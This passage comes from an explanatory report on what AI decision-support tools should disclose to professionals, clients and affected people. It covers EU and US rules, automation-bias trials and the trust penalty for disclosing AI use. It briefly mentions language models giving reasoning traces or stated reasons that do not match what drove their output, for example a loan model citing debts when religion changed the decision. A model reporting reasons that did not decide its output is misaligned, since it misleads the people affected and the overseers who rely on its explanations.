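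The insurer also needs permission to use special-category data for testing. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act gives this permission in exceptional cases, where using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, added the article. Before then, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, the ones it regulates most strictly. The permission now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. The insurer can therefore rely on it whether or not its claims tool counts as high-risk, provided the bias it is looking for could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

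A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, explains the change on the grounds that bias can come from the organisation using a system as well as from its developer, and that systems outside the high-risk group can be biased too. The recital describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which connects the permission to one of the GDPR's exceptions for special-category data.

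The insurer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must use strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, limit reuse, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for such testing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

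These conditions favour starting with a paired test on invented claims, because it doesn't use anyone's real union membership. Real records become easier to justify when invented ones can't answer the question. Invented files may lack the covering letters and job histories that act as proxies for membership in real ones, and they can't show whether the insurer has rejected members' claims more often than other people's.

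Using real records may be difficult when the model belongs to someone else. Article 4a also forbids other parties to receive or access the special-category data, yet the claims tool sends its prompts to an outside company. The article doesn't state whether a company that processes data solely on the insurer's instructions counts as an "other party". The safer course is to run the real claims through the tool without the union field, then match the recommendations with union membership on the insurer's own computers. That would show whether members fare worse, but not whether the tool is responsible, since members may differ from other claimants in ways that properly affect their claims.

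The permission doesn't require the insurer to test anything. An insurer that prefers not to know whether its tool disadvantages union members can delete the field and cite data minimisation as the reason. The European Commission has proposed further changes to the GDPR, including a new ground for processing sensitive data in AI systems where removing it isn't feasible. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, data minimisation would remain one of the safeguards.

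## What the system should tell the professional

An insurer that chooses which fields its claims tool receives should tell the assessor which ones. If the tool worked only from the ten fields in the record, it never had the policy wording or the doctor's letter. A one-line note about this on the screen would have given the assessor good reason to doubt the paragraph about desk work.

Disclosure means telling a particular person, in a form they can use, that AI played a part, what its output was based on, what data it used and what its limits are. An assessor who opens the claims tool already knows that AI is involved, so the other points matter more. They come down to six items, which are filled in below for the invented tool. The entries reuse the invented test on 1,000 old claims, 40 of them under "own-job" policies, which cover people who cannot do their own job.

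| Item | In the documentation | Beside this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | New disability-income claims, not appeals | A notice if this claim is an appeal |
| Inputs | The fields the tool needs and where they come from | Fields used; "doctor's letter: not received" |
| Sources | Which policy documents it draws on, with dates | The clause in this claimant's policy, with a link |
| Tested accuracy | Results for each kind of policy | "Own-job policies: right on 16 of 40 test claims" |
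| Uncertainty | How the tool arrives at its rating, and how often high ratings prove wrong | The rating for this recommendation |
| Known failures | Confuses own-job policies with any-job policies | A reminder, on own-job policies only |

Tested accuracy is how often the tool was right on a group of past cases, while uncertainty is the estimated chance that the current recommendation is wrong. A claim can belong to a group that the tool handles well and still be doubtful, for example because two documents give different dates for the last day worked. The system should also show how many cases the accuracy figure is based on. With only 40 test claims, the tool's true accuracy on own-job policies could plausibly be from about 26% to 55%. Even 55% is a reason for the assessor to work out the answer without the tool.

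The list of inputs should name the fields without repeating their contents. An assessor who sees "diagnosis" on the list knows that the model had the diagnosis, and seeing "union membership" would give the assessor a chance to object.

### Documents and signals

The middle column can be long because people read it once, when they buy the tool, learn to use it or audit it. A busy professional has to understand the right-hand column in a few seconds, so its text must be short and, as far as possible, different for each claim.

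Vendors can easily put an item in the wrong place. If the poor result on own-job policies appears only on page 30 of a manual, an assessor who read it in March is unlikely to remember it in November. If the screen shows the same reminder on every claim, the assessor can't use it to decide which claims to check and will probably stop reading it. The reminder is most useful when ordinary software looks up the kind of policy and shows the reminder only on the four claims in a hundred where the tool tends to fail.

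### The American test for clinical software

US regulators have worked out in some detail what a doctor should be told, in order to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the waveform of an electrocardiogram. It must work from medical information about the patient or from material such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or give them recommendations. Under Criterion 4, it must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

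Software that fails any one criterion is a device. Tools that analyze mammograms and software that gives recommendations to patients are therefore devices, however well their output is explained.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out how a developer can meet Criterion 4. It is guidance and doesn't bind anyone, so developers may use another approach if it lets the professional review the basis independently. FDA recommends disclosing:

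- the intended use, the intended user and the patients the software is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
- in plain language, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, including groups of patients on whom it is untested or performs unevenly
- relevant facts about this patient and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values

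The first three can go in the software or in its labelling, but the last has to appear in the output. FDA thus makes much the same distinction between documents and signals. It also warns against information overload, and advises developers to put what matters most to the decision first and make further detail available. FDA wants adequate background in plain language whether or not the software is proprietary.

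None of this requires the reasoning trace. FDA does think it helps if a doctor can see how the logic was applied to the patient, and one of its examples is matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. A language model's account of the match may not reflect how the model reached its output, but the doctor can still check the account against the guideline. The third item on the list would probably be harder for a general chatbot to meet, since nobody can summarise the validation results for every question a doctor might ask it. The law firm Covington points out that FDA doesn't directly address how products built on generative AI could meet the criteria.

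The guidance replaced a 2022 version, and the main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA previously expected such software to offer a list of options instead, which was awkward when only one was medically sensible. FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics can now qualify. Covington notes that FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

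In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a list of five than when it stood alone. The old preference for lists may therefore not have protected patients much, even if a list reminds the doctor that there are alternatives.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, Cooley, adds that FDA now takes a broader view of what counts as medical information and accepts some tools that give a risk score. Neither firm considers the new version a fundamental shift.

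### Why urgent decisions fare worse

FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in a presentation for the agency, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that FDA made this point under Criterion 3 until 2026. Moving it to Criterion 4 makes the reasoning clearer but changes few outcomes. The presentation includes paired examples of software that does and does not meet the criterion.

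| Can escape device regulation | Remains a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

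An alarm for sepsis also falls on the regulated side, which covers the kind of thing the Epic Sepsis Model does.

The guidance gives automation bias as a further reason. FDA says this bias can lead to errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because no prompt appeared. It adds that the bias increases when people have to act urgently. Cooley objects that FDA supports this with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time.

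The objection is fair, and the trials of professionals described earlier don't isolate the effect of time pressure either. But FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about bias. If reviewing the basis for a recommendation takes five minutes and the patient needs treatment in one, even a calm, sceptical doctor can't use the disclosure. Someone else should then have examined the software beforehand, which is roughly the purpose of regulating it as a device. A harder problem is that FDA has not said how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical.

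The opposite assumption, that a doctor with time to review will do so, seems weaker. Specialists in the PreA trial spent about 15 seconds on each report, although they were seeing ordinary outpatients. Software for such a clinic could meet Criterion 4 by making review possible, even if the doctors almost never reviewed anything.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires disclosure for systems it classes as high-risk, whereas an American developer can use disclosure to avoid having its system regulated as a device.

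Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the specifications for input data and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance on particular groups of people. This information matches most of the middle column in the first table.

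But the deployer is the insurer, so the instructions might never get past its purchasing department. Article 14 covers the person using the system. The system must enable those who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system if necessary. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that give recommendations for people to decide on.

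Making professionals aware of automation bias is a modest aim. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had training that went well beyond awareness, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. An insurer could satisfy the wording of Article 14 by showing staff a slide about automation bias once a year, with little effect on their decisions. The right to disregard the output is more valuable, provided that assessors who disregard it don't have to justify themselves more than those who agree with it.

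These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The omnibus that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They may never apply to the claims tool, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't clearly include deciding a claim under a private disability policy.

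### Source attributes, required and then removed

For a short time, American hospitals had a right to information like that in the middle column. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. In late 2023 it finalised a rule requiring developers of certified software to disclose "source attributes", standard items of information about how a decision-support tool was built, tested and maintained. The rule listed 31 for predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

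According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from a health-IT association, the attributes included the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and who had funded the tool. Developers also had to disclose whether the tool used demographic data or data on social circumstances. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen by clicking through or following a link. Developers had to comply by the end of 2024.

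A year later ONC proposed to remove the requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about the proposal, compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

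National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes both the source attributes and the accompanying duties to manage the tools' risks. ONC kept these changes even though it scaled back its wider plan, removing 14 certification criteria after proposing to remove 34. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. Developers may still have to provide information under their contracts, FDA requirements or anti-discrimination law. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) describes objections from hospitals and clinicians that they would now have to vet AI themselves. ONC has left open the possibility of revisiting the subject in a later rule.

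The complaint about clinical utility is partly fair if the aim was to change how doctors treat patients, since few doctors with a patient in front of them will open a description with 31 headings. But such a description is mainly useful to the people who choose and configure the tool. A hospital that learns that a model was tested only on adults can switch it off in the children's ward without any doctor there having to read the description. A study of individual doctors' decisions would miss that benefit. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they negotiate a contract, although a small rural hospital will have less power to insist on it than a large chain.

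### Testing a traffic light

The evidence is better for signals shown beside a recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two together in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

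ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, explains how the light worked. Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. Even a green light came with the standard warnings about AI.

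Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Choosing the most likely diagnosis earned up to 18 points, and each plausible alternative, correct finding or suitable next step earned up to one (Syfrah, 2026, another copy of the registry entry). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 percentage points on each, which would be substantial protection. However, the interval is wide, and the true average effect could be as small as one or two percentage points.

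The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and couldn't help a physician tell a flawed recommendation from a sound one. The figure probably also overstated the quality of the advice in the trial, half of which was deliberately wrong.

The light may not work as well in a clinic. The researchers had deliberately altered the flawed recommendations, and three capable models had a good chance of detecting the changes. A model's own errors may be harder for other models to detect, because the models were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. If all three raters also confused own-job policies with any-job policies, the claims tool's wrong rejection would get a green light.

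A rating of this kind is also a second piece of AI advice, which the physician may follow as uncritically as the first. A good rating is an improvement even then, but providing one isn't the same as helping physicians judge for themselves.

### A warning flag on 100 claims

The value of a flag depends on how many errors it catches, how many correct recommendations it marks and what people do when it is absent. Suppose the claims tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and the flag marks 14 of the wrong ones and 16 of the correct ones.

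| Recommendation | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The flag is useful even though more than half of the flags are false alarms. A proper check takes five minutes, so an assessor who checked all 100 claims would need more than eight hours and would find an error every 25 minutes on average. An assessor who checks only the 30 flagged claims needs two and a half hours and finds an error about every 11 minutes. If the assessor corrects all 14 errors among them and accepts everything else, 94 claims end correctly instead of 80.

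The system does not flag six of the wrong recommendations. The error rate among the unflagged claims is therefore 6 in 70, or about 9%, which is less than half the overall rate. Finding those six errors would take another 350 minutes, or almost an hour each, and few managers would approve that much time.

The assessor may treat a missing flag as clearance, which FDA calls an error of omission. Without AI prompts, readers in the British breast-screening experiment caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. With prompts, they caught 39%. If assessors behaved in the same way, they would find about 14 of the 20 errors without the flag. With it, they would find the 14 that it marks and about two of the other six, for a total of about 16. But claimants whose errors went unflagged would be worse off, because an assessor working alone would have found about four of those six errors.

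A very careful assessor could do worse overall with the flag. Someone who would have found 17 of the 20 errors unaided finds only 14 if they stop checking unflagged claims. The insurer would see average accuracy rise across the department and might not notice that its best assessors had got worse.

How the tool describes an unflagged claim may therefore matter. A green tick suggests that the recommendation has been approved. A line such as "this check misses 3 errors in 10" is more accurate, though less comforting. None of these studies compared the two, so the benefit of the second is a guess.

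The flag also becomes more annoying as the tool improves. Suppose only 2% of recommendations are wrong and the flag still marks 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Among 1,000 claims it marks 14 errors and 196 sound recommendations, so 14 in every 15 flags are false alarms and the assessor spends 75 minutes for each error found. People learn to dismiss a warning that is usually false. The vendor would have to make the flag more selective, which would probably make it miss more of the remaining errors.

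### Putting doubt into words

A system can also express uncertainty in the text of its answer. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggests that this wording reduced overreliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a similar but weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

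The participants were lay people, and professionals may react differently. The junior solicitor in the insolvency case saw explicit warnings to check the rule and sent it on anyway. Phrases that sound like a hesitant colleague are also odd in software, and an error rate might serve a doctor better.

However it is worded, a warning of doubt helps people decide which advice to follow only if it appears on the recommendations that are more likely to be wrong. A tool that hedged every answer equally would make users more sceptical of good and bad advice alike. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so about 80% of the recommendations it rates at 80% are right. The insurer can test this by grouping old claims by rating and counting the errors in each group. It shouldn't assume that a percentage written by a language model is well calibrated, because the model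 can generate a number as fluently as it generates a reason.

The tool could instead run each claim through the model many times and report how often it reached the same answer. A claim that comes out "reject" in 55 runs of 100 deserves attention. But agreement measures stability, not accuracy, and a model that misinterprets the policy might reject the claim in 98 runs of 100.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

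Other measures change the order of work without changing the information. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them on 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. The paper calls these designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think about the problem themselves. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who already enjoyed demanding thought benefited most.

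A later study suggests that deciding first may make people more resistant to advice in general. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the procedure lowered the reliance level, but there was no evidence that the radiologists chose any better when to rely on the AI. The task didn't take longer, though.

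Making an independent judgement first doesn't reliably protect professionals from wrong advice either. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first but still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the tool was wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a pilot exercise with 185 second-year medical students, accuracy rose after the students consulted an AI chatbot. All of them had ranked their diagnoses beforehand, so the exercise can't show what that step contributed.

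Having assessors decide before they see the tool's output also gives the insurer the first judgements it needs to measure reliance. But an assessor who must reach a view on every claim saves little time by having the tool. The insurer could instead ask for a first judgement only on a random sample of claims, which would be enough to measure reliance, and on the kinds of claim where the tool is known to be weak.

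The tool does worse than a coin toss on claims under own-job policies. An assessor who reads that accuracy figure beside a recommendation should ignore the recommendation, so the insurer would do better to withhold its recommendations on these claims until the vendor has fixed the fault.

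## What clients, courts and affected people should be told

The claimant doesn't see the assessor's screen, so if the assessor confirms the rejection, the claimant has only the insurer's letter to go on. The letter could tell her four things: that the insurer used AI, that it gave the AI her confidential data, why it decided against her, and who checked the recommendation. People tend to call all of these "transparency", but an insurer can disclose any one of them truthfully and completely without disclosing the other three. Similarly, a hospital can label a message "written by AI" without telling the patient where it sent her diagnosis.

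| Statement | Who most needs it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| We used AI | Anyone who would judge the work differently if they knew | They may want to check it or ask for a person |
| We gave it your confidential data | The client or patient | They can refuse, if they hear in time |
| Why we decided as we did | The person who lost by the decision | They can challenge a reason |
| Who checked it | Clients, courts and affected people | They need to know who answers for it |

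A single notice can't cover everything, because people need different information at different times. A client needs to know that her lawyer plans to upload her file while she can still refuse, since afterwards she can only complain. An explanation of a decision has to wait until the decision is made.

The case for telling people only that somebody used AI is the weakest of the four. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of the physician's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me". Another wanted to know, because the physician's opinion would then be partly the AI's. Whether the information matters probably depends on whether the AI changed what the patient is getting, as it does when it supplies the diagnosis but not when it corrects the spelling in a letter.

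### Lawyers and their clients

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 to explain how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion treats confidentiality and use separately. Some AI tools learn from what users type, so one client's information could surface in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool. The lawyer must explain why she wants to use it, what kinds of information she would enter and how others might use that information against the client. A general clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

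The opinion imposes no general duty to disclose the use of AI. A lawyer must tell a client who asks, or whose terms of engagement require it. The lawyer must also disclose it without being asked if AI affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. For example, if a tool estimated the chances of the client who has to choose between a settlement now and a larger sum in two years, she would want to know whether the advice to settle is her lawyer's own judgement. A lawyer who only asked the tool to suggest headings for a blank contract would normally not need to tell the client.

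The law firm Katten notes in *ABA weighs in on generative AI use in legal practice* that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding. Florida's bar, for example, recommends that lawyers get informed consent before using any outside generative AI program in a way that discloses confidential information, whether or not the program learns from what it receives.

In England, the emphasis is more on solicitors' responsibility for their work than on disclosing AI use. According to Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI in law*, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, advises that their duties to the court and the client apply whether or not they or someone they supervise used AI. A solicitor must answer truthfully if a client asks about AI, because misleading a client breaches the conduct rules even without deliberate dishonesty. It is less clear when the solicitor has to bring it up first.

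Sometimes lawyers need to be told that AI was used. In *Al-Haroun*, which the High Court heard together with *Ayinde*, the client had used AI for legal research and passed the results to his solicitor, who put the invented cases into witness statements without checking them. The junior solicitor in *Cork* didn't tell two supervisors that a tool had written the rule. All of these lawyers should have checked anyway, but being told plainly that the material came from AI might have prompted them to.

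### Why courts disagree about declarations

The Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, which took effect in January 2025, is that parties should not have to disclose AI use in their pleadings. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed in 2023 that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the proposal in 2024.

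England may require declarations about AI use for some court documents but not others. The Civil Justice Council, which advises the government and judges on civil courts, proposed this in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. They would not have to declare AI use in written arguments if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. According to the Law Gazette, expert reports might also need a declaration, but uses such as transcription and spell checking would be exempt. The test, quoted in Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*, is essentially whether AI has generated evidence on which the court is asked to rely. The consultation closed on 14 April 2026,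 and a final report is to follow.

It seems right to treat witness statements differently from legal arguments. A judge can look up every authority cited in a legal argument, and the argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a witness statement is valuable because it contains the witness's own recollection, and the judge can't tell from the text whether a model has turned a hesitant memory into a confident one.

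A declaration of AI use in legal arguments would also miss some of the cases that lead people to ask for one. The barrister in *Ayinde* may have used AI without knowing it, so she could have sincerely declared that she had used none. A certificate that a named person has opened and read every cited case is harder to sign by mistake, and it also covers errors unrelated to AI.

### What patients must hear

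California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a clinic or doctor's office produces with generative AI. As passed, it requires each message to include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt, so the notice effectively means that no such provider has checked the message.

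Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell their patients if they use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on the patient's record. Practitioners must also review the records that AI creates, but they must disclose their use of AI even if they have done this review.

California's exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone read the messages, but it doesn't set a standard for the reading. A clinic can omit the notice whether a nurse approves the draft after a few seconds or a doctor compares it with the chart. The Texas duty is harder to avoid, but a line on a registration form may well be enough to meet it. Neither law requires the notice to say where the patient's data went or why the AI suggested what it did.

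### A refused phone contract

People harmed by a decision have the strongest claim to an explanation of it. The leading European ruling on this concerns an Austrian woman, known as CK, who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. It claimed that trade secrets prevented it from telling her more.

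An expert consulted by an Austrian court said the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the calculation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that giving CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, even if the process is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. An invented example is "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years".

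If the company believes that an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

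By the same logic, sending a claimant 30 pages of reasoning trace wouldn't explain why an insurer rejected her claim. It is also hard to show what a language model "actually applied", because its trace may not reflect how it reached its answer. A paired test on her claim would come closer to the kind of explanation the judges suggested.

It is doubtful whether the ruling helps the claimant, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing and an assessor signed the decision in her case. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a score as itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. An assessor who confirms every recommendation arguably draws strongly on the tool, but one who studies the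 file doesn't, so better human review weakens the claimant's right under this provision to learn how the tool reached its recommendation.

### The AI Act and American lenders

The EU AI Act closes part of this gap because it also covers systems that help a person to decide. Under Article 26, organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are doing so. Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on such a system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

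The omnibus postponed the Article 26 duty to 2 December 2027, along with the other duties on these systems. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so nobody should count on it much before then.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its duties are narrow. Developers must, for example, design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This protects the claimant if she discusses her claim with the insurer's chatbot, but Article 50 doesn't require the insurer's rejection letter to mention a tool that only the assessor used.

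A refused borrower would be better protected than the claimant, because the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but may not cover the claims tool. The GDPR's right may not apply to the claimant because a person made the decision, and the Act's may not apply because the tool may not be high-risk. If neither applies, she would have to rely on her contract and ordinary insurance law.

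American lenders have owed refused applicants an explanation since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough, and neither is a reference to internal policy. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The lender also doesn't have to mention AI.

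The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules against many lenders, warned in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance on other matters and could withdraw this warning too, but the duty would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

For most applicants, a specific reason is more useful than being told that AI was used. Someone who reads "length of employment" can send in an older contract, but "we used AI" gives them nothing to dispute. The weakness of the American duty to give specific reasons is that those reasons can be false. If a lender copied its notice from a model like the one that Arcuschin and colleagues tested on loans, a proper-looking notice might cite the applicant's debts when her religion had changed the decision.

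### The trust penalty

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, summarise 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. The participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The researchers put the total at more than 5,000, though *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives it as more than 3,000.

Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording didn't prevent the loss of trust, even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

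Schilke and Reimann think the reason is that people still expect human effort, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, breaks this loss of legitimacy into three parts. Disclosure makes a person's way of working seem less typical, the person seem less committed and the work seem less authentic. Schilke and Reimann worry that the penalty encourages people to hide their use of AI and punishes those who follow disclosure rules.

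Doctors who disclose that they use AI also lose trust, though less. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 3.88 when the advertisement didn't mention AI and 3.61 to 3.66 when it did. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15 for a doctor who used AI to choose treatments, and to 3.32 for one who used it only for administration. Patients may react differently to a doctor they already know. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a similar experiment with 1,030 people, found a stronger effect among younger participants, so there is little reason to expect the penalty to disappear as younger generations replace older ones.

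Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so Schilke and Reimann suggest that openness may be the better policy, but that depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a designer loses 20 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 40 by being exposed. Hiding it then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one half. Voluntary disclosure can therefore put honest people at a disadvantage, which is an argument for requiring everyone to disclose, at least where the information matters.

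### Replies to the experiments

The penalty for disclosing AI use doesn't appear everywhere. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about AI use when there was no disclosure. A disclosure settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that results for advertising were mixed, and that the studies it reviews used only American, Dutch and British samples. According to earlier research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the penalty arises where people believe only some of the material comes from AI. If so, it might shrink once everybody discloses.

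The amount of detail in a notice may also matter. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had people read short news articles that AI had edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles without a notice. In later sessions, some saw a one-line notice and others saw a paragraph that described the AI's role, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

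| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Articles whose source readers chose to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Readers willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice did not measurably reduce trust, and the detailed one reduced it only for lifestyle articles. Still, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred the detailed notice. The study is small, and the articles without a notice always came first, so practice or boredom may explain some of the difference between those articles and the others. Many participants also said they had looked at a source out of interest in the topic rather than distrust.

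A more basic reply is that maximising trust is the wrong goal. None of these experiments establishes how much trust the professor, the designer or the doctor deserved. If a professor lets a chatbot grade essays without reading them, students are right to trust the grades less. Readers in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues opened more sources when they saw a notice, and a claimant whom an insurer has wrongly refused would also benefit from trusting less and checking more. The experiments do show that people trust an organisation or professional less after a disclosure, so organisations will be tempted to choose the vaguest wording the rules allow.

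### When more disclosure makes things worse

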